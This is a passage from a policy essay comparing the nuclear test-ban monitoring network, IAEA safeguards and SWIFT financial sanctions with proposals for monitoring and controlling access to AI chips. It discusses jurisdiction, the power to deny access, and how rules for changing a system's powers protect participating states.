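| Laboratories | 16 | Radioactive material in samples from the stations |

An underground explosion produces fast waves that compress the rock and slower ones that shake it sideways. If the two kinds travel at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂ and arrive Δ*t* seconds apart, the distance to the explosion is

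*d* = Δ*t* × *v*₁ × *v*₂ / (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Seismic P and S waves typically travel at about 8 and 4.5 km per second, so each second between their arrivals adds about 10 km to the distance, and a gap of 100 seconds puts the explosion roughly 1,000 km away. Analysts combine readings from several stations to locate it. They can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake because an earthquake produces stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar size. Only radioactive material can prove that the explosion was nuclear.

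The network detected all six of North Korea's tests, from October 2006 to September 2017. More than 20 seismic stations picked up the first, although it was smaller than one kiloton, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada found traces of radioactive xenon. The gas does not always escape. No station found any after the 2009 test, and after the 2013 test it was first detected 55 days later, in Japan.

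The network has also been used for purposes other than detecting nuclear tests. This is function creep in the literal sense, but none of these uses gave anyone power over a state. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the signatories agreed to send data to tsunami warning centers. In 2011, radionuclide stations tracked the fallout from the Fukushima reactor accident around the world. Infrasound stations recorded the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, and hydroacoustic data helped in the search for an Argentine submarine lost in 2017. Scientists have also used the ocean recordings to identify a population of blue whales.

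The nine missing ratifications only partly explain this lack of power. They prevent on-site inspections, which are available only once the treaty is in force. Even then, an inspection would need 30 votes from a 51-member executive council. If inspectors found proof of a test, the treaty's members could suspend the offender's rights under the treaty, recommend joint measures or take the matter to the United Nations, but they would have no means of their own to stop another test.

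The commission sends out data and analysis but leaves each government to decide whether an explosion was nuclear. Host countries own and operate the stations on their territory, which gives them a further check on the commission. In August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data after an explosion at a missile test site, and a Russian official said that sending it was voluntary.

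### Inspectors who have to refer violations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more authority than the test-ban commission, because its agreements with most countries are in force and entitle it to count nuclear material, install cameras and visit sites. If its governing board finds that a state has broken its obligations, the agency can cut off technical aid and suspend the state's membership rights. For stronger measures, it has to report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

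The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, after the country had expelled inspectors. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the first nuclear test, more than three years later. It moved faster on Iran, imposing sanctions in December 2006 after the board reported the country that February. The IAEA's findings on Iran, including later ones about possible weapons research, helped persuade European governments to go further and cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT. The IAEA had no power to compel Iran, but its evidence helped justify using SWIFT to do so.

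### What separates the two systems

| | SWIFT | Test monitoring | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it carry something its users need? | Yes, payment messages | Not for a state that wants to test | New chips and rented compute do; monitoring software does not |
| Who has jurisdiction? | The EU, with strong American influence | Each host over its own stations | Mainly the United States over design; Taiwan and the Netherlands over manufacturing |
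| Can it deny as well as observe? | Yes, one bank at a time | No | Suppliers and clouds can; location checks cannot; operating licenses could |
| How can its powers change? | By an order from a government | By amending a treaty | By company policy, agency rule or law |

SWIFT and the test-ban network differ in all four respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Adding the IAEA and the internet to the comparison helps a little. The IAEA has legal authority and good information, but it can't withhold anything a determined state needs, and it has to ask others for help. The United States had jurisdiction over internet services that people needed, but it seldom denied access to them. The most likely explanation is that control over something essential makes compulsion possible, while jurisdiction and law determine who can use that control and how easily.

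Most AI developers need advanced chips about as badly as banks need SWIFT. But a disconnected bank loses its next payment, while a developer that can't buy chips falls behind gradually. If world capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported, a developer whose chip stock stayed the same would have 38 percent of its former share after one year and 15 percent after two. Rented compute is much closer to SWIFT, because the provider can end the service the same day.

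Alternatives to American chips could also grow differently from alternatives to SWIFT. A bank gains little from joining a new payment network unless other banks join, whereas a Huawei chip works even if nobody else buys one. Having to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips does hold customers back, but each company can switch when it likes. The harder problem is making enough good chips. American control over chips might therefore last for years while factories catch up, then weaken faster than control over payments, since customers wouldn't have to move together. The comparison with SWIFT is poor for monitoring software alone. Chip owners gain little from it that they couldn't get elsewhere, and unless keeping it were a condition of sale, they could drop it as easily as telephone buyers ignored the Clipper chip.

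AI chips satisfy Farrell and Newman's conditions on jurisdiction better than SWIFT did. Nvidia is an American company, its monitoring software sends readings to its own cloud, and BIS has long experience of export licensing. Kellerman warns that the government could subpoena location data. OFAC did something very similar in 2001, when a copy of SWIFT's records in Virginia was enough for it to subpoena them. Customers in Malaysia would have more protection if the records stayed with them, or if a local authority had to approve each request, as Europol does for SWIFT. The United States has less control over manufacturing, because TSMC is in Taiwan and the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML. A lasting attempt to deny chips to others would need the cooperation of the Taiwanese and Dutch governments.

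SWIFT needed no new technology to cut off a bank, since any network operator can close an account, but a sensor network has no accounts to close. Location checks, power meters and inspectors are like the test-ban stations in this respect, while operating licenses would be like SWIFT. This distinction is only partly reassuring because, as the example of Iran shows, evidence from a system that only observes can justify action through one that can deny access. A record of where chips are would have little effect if a university held it, but more if BIS did, because BIS can refuse the next export license.

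Rules for changing a system's powers protect its users only if governments have to follow them. SWIFT's owners elect its board, but neither OFAC nor the EU needed their votes to change how SWIFT was used. Amending the test-ban treaty would require a majority of its members with none voting against, so a single state could block a new power to compel. American tools for AI chips are more like SWIFT, since Nvidia and BIS can both change their rules without a vote in Congress. An international body could have rules like the test-ban treaty's, although MIRI's draft would let the United States and China amend the agreement without the other members' consent.

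Strict limits like these make it easier to persuade countries to take part. Nearly 90 countries have agreed to host parts of the test-ban network, and so many would probably not have agreed if the commission could use the data to shut down their laboratories. But AI inspectors would need more cooperation than the test-ban commission does. Shock waves from an explosion cross borders without the responsible government's permission, while a training run emits no comparable signal. Someone has to let inspectors into the data center or make the chips report their own activity, and a state that agrees to either will want to know what else that access could be used for.
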